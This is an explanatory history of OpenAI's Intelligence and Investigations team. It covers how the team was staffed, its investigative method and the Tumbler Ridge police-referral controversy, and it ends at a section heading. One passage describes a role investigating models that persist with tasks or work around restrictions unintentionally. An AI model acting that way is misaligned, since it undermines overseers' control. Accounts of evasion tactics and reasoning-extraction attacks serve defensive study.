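# The Formation and History of OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations Team

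## How the team was formed and staffed

OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team looks for people who use the company's products to run scams, spread propaganda, support hacking or do other harm. It bans their accounts, passes evidence to other companies and publishes reports on some of the cases. OpenAI named the team in an announcement on 14 February 2024, the same month that its best-known member, the investigator Ben Nimmo, joined from Meta. The company has said very little about how the team started, but job advertisements and staff profiles suggest that it was probably at work by December 2023.

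The team's work draws on two older fields, trust and safety and threat intelligence. Trust and safety teams write and enforce rules on how people may use an online company's products. At the big platforms, as Reuters noted in *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023), that has meant trying to limit hate speech, misinformation and other harmful content. Threat intelligence is the study of who is attacking or abusing a system, how they work and what they want. A moderator can often judge a post without knowing who wrote it, but a threat intelligence analyst starts from the threat actor, meaning a person, group or state agency that carries out harmful activity online. The analyst tries to reach an attribution, which is a judgement, with a stated degree of confidence, about who is behind an operation. The usual aim is disruption, which means stopping or hindering the threat actor,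 mostly by banning accounts and sharing evidence with others.

OpenAI needs investigators because it cannot prevent all misuse by training its models to refuse bad requests, as Nimmo explained at a public event in June 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Some requests are so dangerous that the model should always refuse them, but a request for a tweet supporting a candidate is not one of them. A voter might ask for such a tweet and post it under their own name, and nobody should mind. Somebody associated with Chinese law enforcement might ask for almost the same tweet and post it from a fake American account. That is a covert influence operation, a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Because the two requests are nearly identical, a filter strict enough to stop the second user would also stop the first. Investigators are needed to find out who the users are and what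 they do with the text.

Nimmo was talking mainly about his own speciality, but his argument also applies surprisingly well to hacking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, published on 14 February 2024, reported that five state-linked groups had mostly wanted translation, open-source research, help with coding errors and basic scripting, the same help that many ordinary customers want.

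### Trust and safety before 2024

OpenAI had staff looking for misuse well before it had a team with this name. *Trust & Safety Operations Analyst, Platform Abuse*, an OpenAI job advertisement, describes trust and safety as a small team inside Applied AI, the group that turned the company's models into products. A subteam called Platform Abuse specialised in detecting new threats. The advertisement is dated 20 October, without a year. The year is probably 2021, because the text mentions the launch of the coding assistant Copilot in summer 2021 but not the image generator DALL-E 2, which followed in April 2022, or ChatGPT. October 2022 is also possible if OpenAI was reusing old text.

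If that is right, the group was formed shortly before its first head, Dave Willner, took the post in February 2022, the date given by Reuters. His biography at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, *Dave Willner*, describes a career in content policy. He started at Facebook in 2008 helping users reset passwords, joined its original team of moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies. He later built the community policy team at Airbnb, left in 2021, and worked for OpenAI as a consultant before he took charge of trust and safety.

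Willner and Todor Markov, an applied safety researcher at OpenAI, described the job on an Integrity Institute podcast for people in the same field. *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, Sahar Massachi's summary for the institute, describes work ranging from large questions about what powerful models might do to keeping DALL-E from drawing nudity on its launch day. Massachi came away thinking that the problem was better understood as one of bad behaviour and bad actors than of the literal text people produce. That is close to the premise of the later investigations team, although Willner's staff also had many other duties.

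ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought more users and more specialised jobs. One subteam, Scaled Enforcement, applied the company's usage policies through a mixture of automation and manual review, according to the job listing *Operations Program Manager, Trust & Safety*. Platform Abuse kept the unfamiliar cases. In its listing for a *Technical Safety Analyst*, OpenAI said it believed that most of the ways people would abuse its technology had yet to be invented. It also sought a fraud specialist for the same group, advertised as *Fraud Technical Investigator, Platform Abuse*. Trust and safety therefore already separated routine enforcement from open-ended investigation.

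Willner left in July 2023, citing the strain the job put on his family life. Reuters reported that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, would manage the team directly for the time being, that Willner would advise until the end of the year, and that OpenAI wanted a "technically-skilled lead" to replace him.

In the same month, OpenAI and several other AI developers made voluntary commitments at the White House, which included sharing information about AI risks. Seven months later, OpenAI said its exchange of information with industry partners about state-linked misuse reflected its "voluntary commitment" to safe, secure and transparent AI, presumably the one made at the White House. The commitments may have strengthened the case for a dedicated team, since OpenAI needed somebody to collect the information it had promised to share, but there is no direct evidence that they led to one.

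### When the team began

The firmest date for the team is still 14 February 2024, when OpenAI listed Intelligence and Investigations first among the teams that investigate malicious actors, ahead of Safety, Security and Integrity. The announcement did not present the team as new.

The job advertisements suggest an earlier date, though each needs careful interpretation. OpenAI posted *Technical Investigator, Intel & Investigations* on 19 December. The year is not given, but 2023 fits best. The listed staff benefits match those in advertisements that followed ChatGPT's launch, so the post probably does not date from much later. December 2022 looks too early because OpenAI was still recruiting for Platform Abuse after ChatGPT came out, and at much lower pay. The salary range for the technical safety analyst ended at $220,000, where the range for the technical investigator began.

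OpenAI's next advertisement, *Analyst, Intelligence & Investigations*, is dated 25 January, probably 2024. The analyst would report to a "Lead of Intelligence and Investigations Analysis", so the team already had at least one layer of management below its head. *Global Investigations Manager*, dated 23 March 2024, advertised a job running investigations, reporting to a "Head of Intelligence and Investigations" and working with separate Collections and Analysis teams.

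OpenAI's advertisement did not name the head of the team. *William McCants*, a profile in the online staff directory The Org, lists McCants in the post since December 2023. He had spent the previous six years at Google, where his posts included director of intelligence for trust and safety. Before that he directed a project on US relations with the Islamic world at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and he had also been a senior adviser on counterterrorism at the State Department. This is a single directory entry that OpenAI has not confirmed, and it does not show whether anyone held the job before him. But its date agrees with the advertisements, which makes it more credible.

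There is little evidence that McCants was Willner's successor, although he arrived just as Willner's advisory period was due to end. OpenAI had wanted a technical lead for all of trust and safety, while McCants came from intelligence work to run what appears to be one part of it.

The case for continuity with Platform Abuse is stronger. The older advertisement for that subteam begins its list of duties with "Detect, respond to, and escalate platform abuse incidents", and the December advertisement begins with the same phrase, but with "safety incidents" in place of "platform abuse incidents". The next duty, finding new ways to scale detection with language models, is also nearly identical, and both jobs came with an on-call rotation and a warning about disturbing material. Platform Abuse may have become the new team or given it some of its people, or a recruiter may have reused a template.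 OpenAI has not explained the connection, given the founding date or named the founder in any public document found so far.

On this evidence, OpenAI most likely set up the team in the second half of 2023, between Willner's departure and mid-December, and gave it the investigative work that Platform Abuse had been doing. The team may have started earlier, under Willner. The evidence does not support the idea that Nimmo founded it. His title is principal investigator, and by the time he arrived the team already had a name, vacancies and, if The Org is right, a head.

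OpenAI also advertised for people from Nimmo's field. In the December advertisement, it asked for technical analysts with a background in trust and safety and described misuse in general terms. In an undated advertisement for a *Technical Investigator, Threat Intelligence*, it gave influence operations as its example of malicious use and wanted at least two years' experience tracking them or other threat actors. Without a date for the second advertisement, it is unclear whether OpenAI began looking for such people before or after Nimmo arrived.

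### Ben Nimmo's career and hiring

The fullest account of Nimmo's working life is Cat Zakrzewski's October 2024 Washington Post profile, *Meet the Russian troll hunter who doesn’t trust kettles in US hotels*. He calls himself a medievalist by training, studied at Cambridge, and covered the Baltic states as a reporter for the German news agency Deutsche Presse-Agentur. In 2007 a drunk rioter in Estonia broke his nose during unrest that Russian state broadcasters had helped stir up. He speaks Russian and about half a dozen other languages.

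In 2011 he became a press officer at NATO, where he saw a constant flow of Russian disinformation aimed at the alliance. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, he began to study influence operations full time. He helped found the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, and in November 2016 he argued in an article for CNN that the Kremlin was using networks of fake and partly automated accounts to shift the American election debate. Researchers in his position had no access to the platforms' internal data, so they had to build a case from public posts and explain it to people who had never heard of a bot. The reports he later wrote for OpenAI show both habits.

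He then became the first head of investigations at Graphika, a firm that analyses social media. There, in 2019, he identified and named Spamouflage, a Chinese network that hid its political posts among pictures of food and scenery. His literary training helped him investigate another pro-China network, where he noticed a stray mention of Van Helsing and worked out that the operator had filled the accounts' biographies with text from *Dracula*. At Graphika he also devised the Breakout Scale, which rates an influence operation by how far its content spreads beyond its own accounts.

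Facebook, now Meta, hired him in February 2021 to lead its global threat intelligence work. It was his first job at a platform, and the company could remove the accounts he found. According to Zakrzewski, he became the public face of Meta's effort to protect the 2022 midterm elections and exposed China-based accounts that posed as liberal Americans in Florida, Texas and California. OpenAI offered a different view of the same people, because investigators at a chatbot company may see an operator drafting a post before it appears on a social network.

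Zakrzewski reports that observers widely read the appointment as an attempt to avoid the mistakes social media companies had made in earlier elections, above all in 2016. Mark Zuckerberg dismissed as "crazy" the idea that falsehoods on Facebook could have influenced that year's result. Journalists, researchers and government investigators then took years to uncover how far the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts, had gone to help elect Donald Trump. OpenAI's new product might do similar damage, and policymakers were wary of it. Hiring in February gave the company about nine months to look for misuse itself before the presidential election on 5 November 2024.

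That reading makes sense, but it is an outside interpretation, and the profile quotes nobody at OpenAI giving it as the reason. Later events are consistent with it. About three months after Nimmo started, OpenAI published his first findings on influence operations. In June he briefed national security officials in Washington, some of whom had printed the report and marked it with tabs. Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official who now leads OpenAI's national security policy and partnerships, went with him.

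### Size and later recruits

In October 2024, Zakrzewski wrote that Nimmo was one of "only a handful" of people at OpenAI who worked full time on threat investigations, and that Meta and other large technology companies had far larger teams. The whole Intelligence and Investigations team was probably larger than a handful, since that description covers only full-time threat investigators and the March advertisement had already mentioned Collections and Analysis staff. It is still the only published indication of the team's size, and it is now two years old.

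The team has almost certainly grown since. At the event OpenAI recorded in June 2026, Nimmo said the team had specialists in child safety, scams, terrorism and violent activities, as well as his own field. Headcount has also become a worse measure of what the team can do. He and his colleague Albert Zhang described handing much of the first search through the data to AI agents, and Zhang said he might arrive at work to find about five possible cases waiting for review.

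Zhang, who focuses on threat actors in China, joined from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank where he led research on the national security implications of new technology. OpenAI's *Scams in the Age of AI* (2025) introduced Jack Stubbs, who leads the work on scams and fraud. His career closely resembles Nimmo's. He reported from Russia and Ukraine for Reuters, moved into cybersecurity, and then became chief intelligence officer at Graphika. OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026) lists Tobias Peyerl as head of strategic intelligence and analysis, though it is unclear whether that post belongs to the team.

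The team members OpenAI presents to the public are mostly former journalists and open-source researchers who know a particular country or kind of crime. Its job advertisements suggest a second, less visible group of technical staff. OpenAI wanted its technical investigators to have at least four years of experience in technical analysis or investigations, especially with SQL and Python, and it listed a high-level US security clearance as a useful qualification for the manager's post. Nimmo says he is not a "techie", so he presumably relies on these colleagues a good deal.

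## The team's mission, place in OpenAI and way of working

The team's mission has grown along with its staff. In the March 2024 advertisement for an investigations manager, OpenAI said the team sought to "detect and disrupt abuse". In a 2026 advertisement for a Technical Intelligence Analyst, OpenAI kept most of the paragraph describing the team but said it now seeks to "rapidly identify and mitigate abuse and strategic risks".

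OpenAI has not defined "strategic risks". The best clue is its description of the group the analyst would join, Strategic Intelligence and Analysis, which monitors and forecasts real-world abuse, geopolitical risks and strategic threats. Investigators can ban a scammer's account, but they can't address geopolitical risks that way, so the group's main product is advice to the people who decide on OpenAI's products, safeguards and partnerships.

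Several 2026 advertisements for investigators still describe the team's work as finding misuse, "especially new types of abuse", as OpenAI did in 2024. OpenAI seems to have added forecasting to the team's investigative work.

### A wider remit

For its early threat intelligence post, OpenAI asked for only two years' experience tracking threat actors. In 2026 it wanted an *Abuse Investigator* with at least twelve years' experience with violent offenders, extremists or similar cases, which could come from police work, psychology or social work. The investigator would handle urgent threats to life, take on-call shifts and see material related to child safety. Another *Abuse Investigator* (2026) post, listed in March for New York, also focused on violent threats.

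OpenAI sought an investigator for national security work who had at least ten years' experience, could hold a government security clearance and, ideally, spoke Chinese, Arabic, Farsi or Hindi. For a *Technical Abuse Investigator*, it listed child exploitation, terrorism, fraud and distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of another) among the areas of expertise.

This widening may be smaller than it looks. A larger team can hire specialists for work that generalists used to do, and even the earliest job advertisements warned applicants about violent and sexual material.

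The post of *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)* differs most clearly from the team's other investigations, which start from a person who may be breaking the rules. This investigator looks for cases in which a model acts with increasing independence, for example by persisting with a task or working around a restriction in a way nobody intended. The user may have done nothing wrong in these cases, and the investigator has to explain the model's own behaviour.

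### Where the team sits

The team reports to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who also oversees the legal department. Kwon described this arrangement in a September 2026 statement to NPR, quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). It is unclear whether the team's head reports to Kwon directly.

OpenAI's 2026 job advertisements name only one group inside the team, Strategic Intelligence and Analysis. An undated advertisement for a *Special Investigations Manager* describes another, a "small but growing" group of technical investigators and experts on particular kinds of abuse. That group may since have changed its name or merged with others.

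Investigators work with several other teams at OpenAI. The early threat intelligence advertisement listed policy, legal and security as partners, and the 2026 national security advertisement adds integrity and global affairs. Global affairs, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, handles public relations, public policy and political relationships. Its addition suggests that investigations now matter more to OpenAI's dealings with governments. OpenAI has also advertised for a *Strategic Narrative and Impact Lead* inside the team, who would work with global affairs and communications to explain the team's findings to officials and the public.

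A reorganisation of OpenAI's safety work in summer 2026 probably did not move the team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the company said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Kwon's statement about two weeks later put the investigators under a different executive, but there is no earlier public record of the team's reporting line, so a change is possible. Two parts of the company now work on AI self-improvement, and OpenAI has not explained how they divide the subject.

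The overlap with the Security department is greater. Security has its own Threat Intelligence team, which protects OpenAI's technology, staff and infrastructure from attackers. In its advertisement for a *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering*, OpenAI said that team also investigates people who misuse the models in cyber operations. The Intelligence and Investigations team has done similar work since at least February 2024. A third group of analysts, who assess physical threats to staff and executives, is easier to distinguish from the Intelligence and Investigations team. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Protective Intelligence & Threat Analyst* describes a job supporting Corporate Security.

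A case from summer 2026 could have belonged to either of the first two teams. On 30 September, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped an attempt to extract the normally hidden reasoning its models produce while working through a task. A rival could use this reasoning to copy a model's abilities. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July, saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it shut the campaign down.

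No source found so far identifies the team that handled the case. Threat Intelligence is responsible for protecting OpenAI's technology, but distillation is also one of the Intelligence and Investigations team's listed specialities. OpenAI published the post under the heading "Security", but this is weak evidence for either team because OpenAI has used the same heading for its general threat reports.

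### How an investigation works

OpenAI has not published the team's procedure, but its advertisements and reports show most of the steps. The International Burke Institute case is a useful example because OpenAI released much of the evidence on 25 August 2026, in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*. The company did not name the investigators, but they presumably came from the team, since covert influence operations are one of its main subjects.

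Investigations start with leads, some of which come from classifiers, automated systems that sort material into categories such as harmless or possibly violent. In 2024 the investigations manager's duties included overseeing the monitoring of these systems for anomalies, as well as following up leads found outside OpenAI's products. Other companies also supply leads, and OpenAI credited information-sharing with Microsoft for its action against the five state-linked groups in February 2024. In the Burke case the lead was a set of AI-generated social media posts, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it noticed them.

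Investigators then examine what the accounts have been doing. They search large datasets with SQL, a database language, and use Python and OpenAI's coding tool Codex to automate some of the analysis. OpenAI's models also help them follow leads and assess what a threat actor is trying to achieve. OpenAI could see that the Burke operators wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian, whereas a social network would have seen only the finished comments.

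The team then looks for links elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors seldom keep to one platform. They may also use several AI models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that one Russia-based operator used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be for another company's video model. OpenAI also confirmed that Anthropic had reported on a threat actor that OpenAI had disrupted.

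In the Burke case, investigators found the generated posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Many promoted the website of the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. One operator wrote posts in German for a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye.

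The website was the core of the operation. It claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that presented Russia favourably. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration came from the Migration Policy Institute but carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. OpenAI's models had not produced the articles or the country reports, so investigators who looked only at ChatGPT activity would have missed most of the false institution.

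OpenAI judged that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia", but did not name an agency or company behind them. One article on the website called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", using the word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, which suggests machine translation from one of them. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute, but said it could not determine how they were connected to the operators.

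This restraint makes the Russian attribution more credible. In the distillation case, by contrast, OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, but as Johnson noted, it cited no technical evidence.

Reporters confirmed parts of the Burke account. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University whom the website listed as an expert, said she had no association with the institute (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). Some other listed experts had died before the institute was founded. The institute insisted that it was a legitimate think tank and argued that other people's use of its work did not prove coordination. That is a fair point about the link to Russia, which OpenAI left partly open, but it does not explain the copied articles.

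Once investigators have enough evidence, OpenAI can disable accounts, end a service or limit access to it. It banned the Burke operators, but a ban does not remove what they have built elsewhere. The institute's website was still online two days after OpenAI published its findings.

OpenAI therefore depends on other organisations to complete its work. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), it argued for sharing findings with hosting providers, software developers, social media companies and open-source researchers, and said that their investigations helped its own. OpenAI shared information about the distillation campaign with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The Burke report mentions no private sharing with the platforms involved, although some may have taken place.

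The last step is to share the findings. Policy teams can use them to revise OpenAI's rules, and engineers can use them to build safeguards that catch similar cases automatically. After the distillation campaign, for instance, OpenAI fixed the bug the operators had exploited, tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring.

### The Online Operations Kill Chain

An investigation like this produces many prompts, posts, websites and account details. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023), published while Nimmo was still at Meta, sets out a method for organizing such evidence called the Online Operations Kill Chain. A kill chain is the sequence of steps that an attacker goes through. Blocking one step can disrupt at least part of an operation, and blocking many can stop it altogether.

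Earlier kill chains usually dealt with a single kind of threat, such as hacking or influence operations. Nimmo and Hutchins wanted one that also covered scams, harassment and terrorist recruitment, because all of these need basics such as internet addresses, accounts and some form of disguise. They divided an operation into ten phases, though few operations go through them all. OpenAI did not use the kill chain in its Burke report, but the published evidence fits it fairly well.

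| Phase | What it covers | Evidence in the Burke case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring assets | Obtaining accounts, websites, premises or software | A website registered in February 2025, ChatGPT and social media accounts, Telegram channels |
| Disguising assets | Making them look authentic | An Israeli address, real academics' names, a channel posing as American |
| Gathering information | Research, scraping and copying | Articles copied from real publications |
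| Coordinating and planning | Organising people and activity | Possibly the Russian summaries of Telegram channels that one operator requested |
| Testing platform defences | Finding out what gets caught | None reported |
| Evading detection | Repeated efforts to avoid being caught | VPNs to hide the users' location, instructions to remove Russian turns of phrase |
| Indiscriminate engagement | Posting without trying to reach a particular audience | Posts on the institute's own accounts |
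| Targeted engagement | Putting material in front of chosen people | Replies to real Substack users, German posts for a German channel |
| Compromising assets | Taking over accounts or information | None reported |
| Enabling longevity | Surviving exposure or bans | The institute's public denial, if it was part of the operation |

Investigators can use such a record to look for the earliest point at which they could have caught the operation, and to compare the operation with other cases. If influence operators, scammers and hackers all disguise their accounts in the same way, a tool that detects the disguise will be more useful than one built for a single case. A shared list of phases also helps organisations combine what they know. In the Burke case, OpenAI could see the prompts, Telegram could see how its channels were run, and the website's host may have known who was paying for the site.

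The kill chain also helps investigators decide whether banned users who come back are running a new operation or continuing the old one. Nimmo and Hutchins count an operation as new only if it has changed most of its methods for acquiring and disguising assets.

It fits OpenAI's work less well in other respects. It has no separate phase for producing content, which many influence operators want ChatGPT to do. Nimmo and Hutchins also designed it mainly for analyzing operations in which people target other people, so it will probably be less useful for investigating a model that acts on its own. It covers only what investigators can observe or establish with high confidence, which excludes guesses about an operation's strategic goal.

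### Violent threats and referrals to police

In cases involving violent threats, the team has to judge whether a user might hurt somebody, and OpenAI has to decide whether to tell the police. The company's handling of one such case has led to dozens of lawsuits.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had considered referring it to the police. They decided against it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account and told the police about it.

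The plaintiffs identify the reviewers' team, which the letter does not name, as Intelligence and Investigations. They allege that the team found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). In thirty complaints filed on 2 September 2026, they also allege that Lehane's global affairs team overruled the investigators. No court has tested these claims.

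Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to him. He said the team and the legal department worked to define the standards for police referrals and applied them to difficult cases, which confirms the team's role in referrals generally. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether investigators recommended calling the police in this case, which is the more important allegation. The 2026 job advertisements show that investigators work with global affairs on cases, but they are not evidence that global affairs can overrule them.

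OpenAI's threshold for reporting users to police at the time was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as Seek Your Sounds reported. The company defended a high threshold by arguing that an unexpected police visit can itself cause distress. Reporting too many people is harmful, particularly when most violent conversations with a chatbot probably don't lead to violence. But the old rule required evidence that a chat log might not contain, since someone planning an attack may never tell ChatGPT the target, the method and the date.

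OpenAI has since changed the rule. O'Leary wrote that a case could now qualify for referral even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts helped assess difficult cases. Under the new rule, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

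About two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that work on the new criteria had begun "several months ago". If the more flexible criteria were already in force before the attack, OpenAI apparently did not apply them to accounts it had already banned.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for the failure to alert the police. But Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, said the company had made no meaningful effort to address the harm, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people examining AI companies' safety systems were those who profited from them, and argued that companies should have to report violent threats.

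British Columbia filed its own lawsuit in California in September. Sharma said OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI has lost a bid to keep the logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). The logs should make it easier to judge whether the reviewers missed an imminent threat or applied a rule that was too strict.

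## What the team has published since February 2024

OpenAI began publishing the team's cases on 14 February 2024, in the announcement that named the team. Outsiders may yet learn about the Tumbler Ridge case from a court, but they know about most of the team's other cases only because OpenAI chose to publish them.

### The first disclosure

With Microsoft's help, OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to five state-affiliated hacking groups: Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon from China, Crimson Sandstorm from Iran, Emerald Sleet from North Korea and Forest Blizzard from Russia. Many of their requests were mundane, but the topics suggest what each group was after. Forest Blizzard researched satellite communications and radar imaging. Emerald Sleet looked for experts on defence in the Asia-Pacific region and drafted text that could be used for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords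 or other access through fraudulent messages). Salmon Typhoon translated technical papers and collected public information about intelligence agencies. Charcoal Typhoon researched companies and security tools, and Crimson Sandstorm wanted help with app and web development. OpenAI thought these two groups had also generated text for phishing.

The weather names come from Microsoft, which names such groups from the same country after the same kind of weather. The company's Threat Intelligence team published the technical details in its own post on the same day. OpenAI did not say which company spotted the accounts first. Microsoft probably supplied most of the knowledge about who the groups were, while OpenAI could see what they typed and block them. In October 2025, OpenAI was still sorting hackers' requests into a set of categories, and it linked to Microsoft's February 2024 post for them.

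OpenAI promised to keep telling the public, "when warranted", about misuse by state-affiliated actors and its response. That left the company to decide what was worth publishing, and it doesn't appear to have ever promised a schedule. It has since gone beyond the promise by also publishing many cases that involve criminals or marketing companies and have no clear link to a state.

### Dates and numbers

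The main reports' publication dates do not fit a monthly schedule, although SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) described the October 2025 report as part of a monthly series. The table below gives the number of days since the previous main report, as a range where OpenAI dated a report only by month. The intervals exclude the August 2024 case, a single Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to write about the US election, the Israel-Hamas war and the Olympics, according to Roth in *OpenAI says Iran tried to influence US elections with ChatGPT*. OpenAI's list of its past reports, published in October 2026, also omits this case.

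| Date | Days since last main report | Cases | Website heading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 February 2024 | – | Five state-affiliated hacking groups | Security |
| 30 May 2024 | 106 | Five influence operations | Security |
| August 2024 | – | One Iranian influence operation | – |
| 9 October 2024 | 132 | More than 20 operations since January (a running total) | Safety, Global Affairs |
| 21 February 2025 | 135 | Eight: three influence operations, two scams, one each on surveillance, fake job applicants and hacking | Global Affairs, Security |
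| June 2025 | 100–129 | Ten: five influence operations, two on hacking, one scam, one on fake job applicants, one mixing influence with attempts to deceive officials | Global Affairs |
| 7 October 2025 | 99–128 | Seven: three on hacking, two influence operations, one on scams, one on abuses linked to the Chinese state | Global Affairs |
| February 2026 | 117–144 | Seven: four influence operations, two scams, one on the targeting of Americans | – |
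| 10 June 2026 | 102–129 | Two influence operations | Global Affairs |
| 25 August 2026 | 76 | One influence operation | Global Affairs |
| 8 October 2026 | 44 | Two influence operations | Safety |

Until June 2026, a main report came out roughly every three and a half to four and a half months. The next two intervals between reports were much shorter. The October 2026 report seems to be the latest in the series.

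The table also omits the distillation case of 30 September 2026, because it is unclear which team handled it. If it belongs in the series, the last gap, which is 44 days, splits into gaps of 36 and 8 days.

OpenAI has been publishing reports more often, but they cover fewer cases in total. The three reports after the February 2025 report covered at least 24 cases in about a year, while the three after the February 2026 report covered five in seven or eight months. OpenAI has not explained the drop, which may partly be because the recent reports go into more detail on each case.

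These numbers cover only what OpenAI chose to publish, so they are a poor guide to how much misuse there is. In its October 2025 report, the company counted more than 40 networks it had "disrupted and reported" since February 2024. Adding the twelve cases published since then gives a rough total above 50, which is inexact because some of the operators were returning ones. There is no public count of the cases the team closed without writing them up.

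### From hackers to influence operations

Michigan Public (2024) called the May 2024 report the first of its kind from OpenAI. It was the company's first on influence operations, as the February announcement had covered only hacking groups. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (OpenAI, 2024) describes five operations that OpenAI had disrupted in the previous three months: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one run by STOIC, a commercial company in Israel. Researchers already knew of at least three of them, including Spamouflage, the network Nimmo had named in 2019.

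One of the Russian operations, which OpenAI called "Bad Grammar", was new. It ran mainly on Telegram and targeted audiences in Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states and the United States. The people behind it used OpenAI's models to fix the code for a Telegram bot (an automated account) and to write short political comments in Russian and English, which then appeared on Telegram.

Bad Grammar, an operation that generated fake comments and posted them on Telegram, was close to what many people feared when ChatGPT came out. The comments were more or less the whole operation, and anyone in the right channels could have read them.

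Even in these early cases, operators mixed AI text with material they had written by hand or copied from elsewhere. Some also mistakenly published the model's refusal messages on their websites and social media accounts.

By the time OpenAI published *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), four weeks before the US election, the team was also finding operations that generated pictures. Nimmo described the change at an OpenAI event in October 2025, giving the example of "Stop News", a Russian operation that produced cartoons and bright posters in a 1930s style. He thought they were meant to catch the eye of somebody scrolling, and nobody would have mistaken them for photographs. The same operators later returned to generate video prompts that seemed to be meant for another company's model.

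Nimmo also described what happened to the operation that both OpenAI and Anthropic had caught. After OpenAI banned it in mid-2024, its operators tried to return a couple of times and failed, and their social media accounts stopped posting for about ten weeks. The accounts then started again, with text that OpenAI's models had not written. Nimmo did not know where the operators went after Anthropic also banned them.

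### Surveillance and office work

The February 2025 report widened the scope the most, adding the team's first published cases on scams and surveillance. The surveillance case, "Peer Review", involved a group of accounts that likely originated in China. Their users wrote in Chinese, were active during business hours in mainland China, and seemed to type their prompts by hand.

They wanted help with a product called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". They said the tool would read posts on X, Facebook, YouTube, Telegram and other platforms, and pick out conversations about Chinese politics, above all calls to join protests over human rights in China, and that the findings would go to the Chinese authorities. Some of the text ChatGPT proofread for them included claims that reports had already reached Chinese embassies, as well as intelligence agents watching protests in the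 United States, Germany and Britain.

OpenAI could not verify any of this. It found no sign that the tool ran on OpenAI's models, and the code that one user asked ChatGPT to debug mostly referred to Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download. OpenAI banned the accounts because its policies forbid unauthorised monitoring of people, but it could not stop the tool itself.

Unlike Bad Grammar, Peer Review involved very little material meant for publication, and investigators could not find the few social media comments that the users did generate. A social network would have had almost no evidence to work from. The users used ChatGPT for office work, such as writing sales pitches, translating documents and checking code. One had it write what looked like an end-of-year performance review, including a claim that its subject had produced phishing emails for clients in China.

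Paperwork of this kind has since become one of the team's best sources. In June 2025 OpenAI described a probable Chinese influence operation, "Sneer Review", whose operators had used ChatGPT to draft a performance review of their campaign. The review described step by step how they had built and run the network, and closely matched what investigators saw online. In October 2025 the team reported on someone, probably working for a Chinese government body, who wanted a proposal for a system to track the travel of Uyghurs, a persecuted Muslim minority in China.

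The most detailed example, published in February 2026, involved a single account linked to a person in Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert influence operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Later the same user asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the reports described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Investigators found online activity consistent with some of the tactics the user described, although officials may exaggerate when they write to their superiors.

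### Scams, and what the reports leave out

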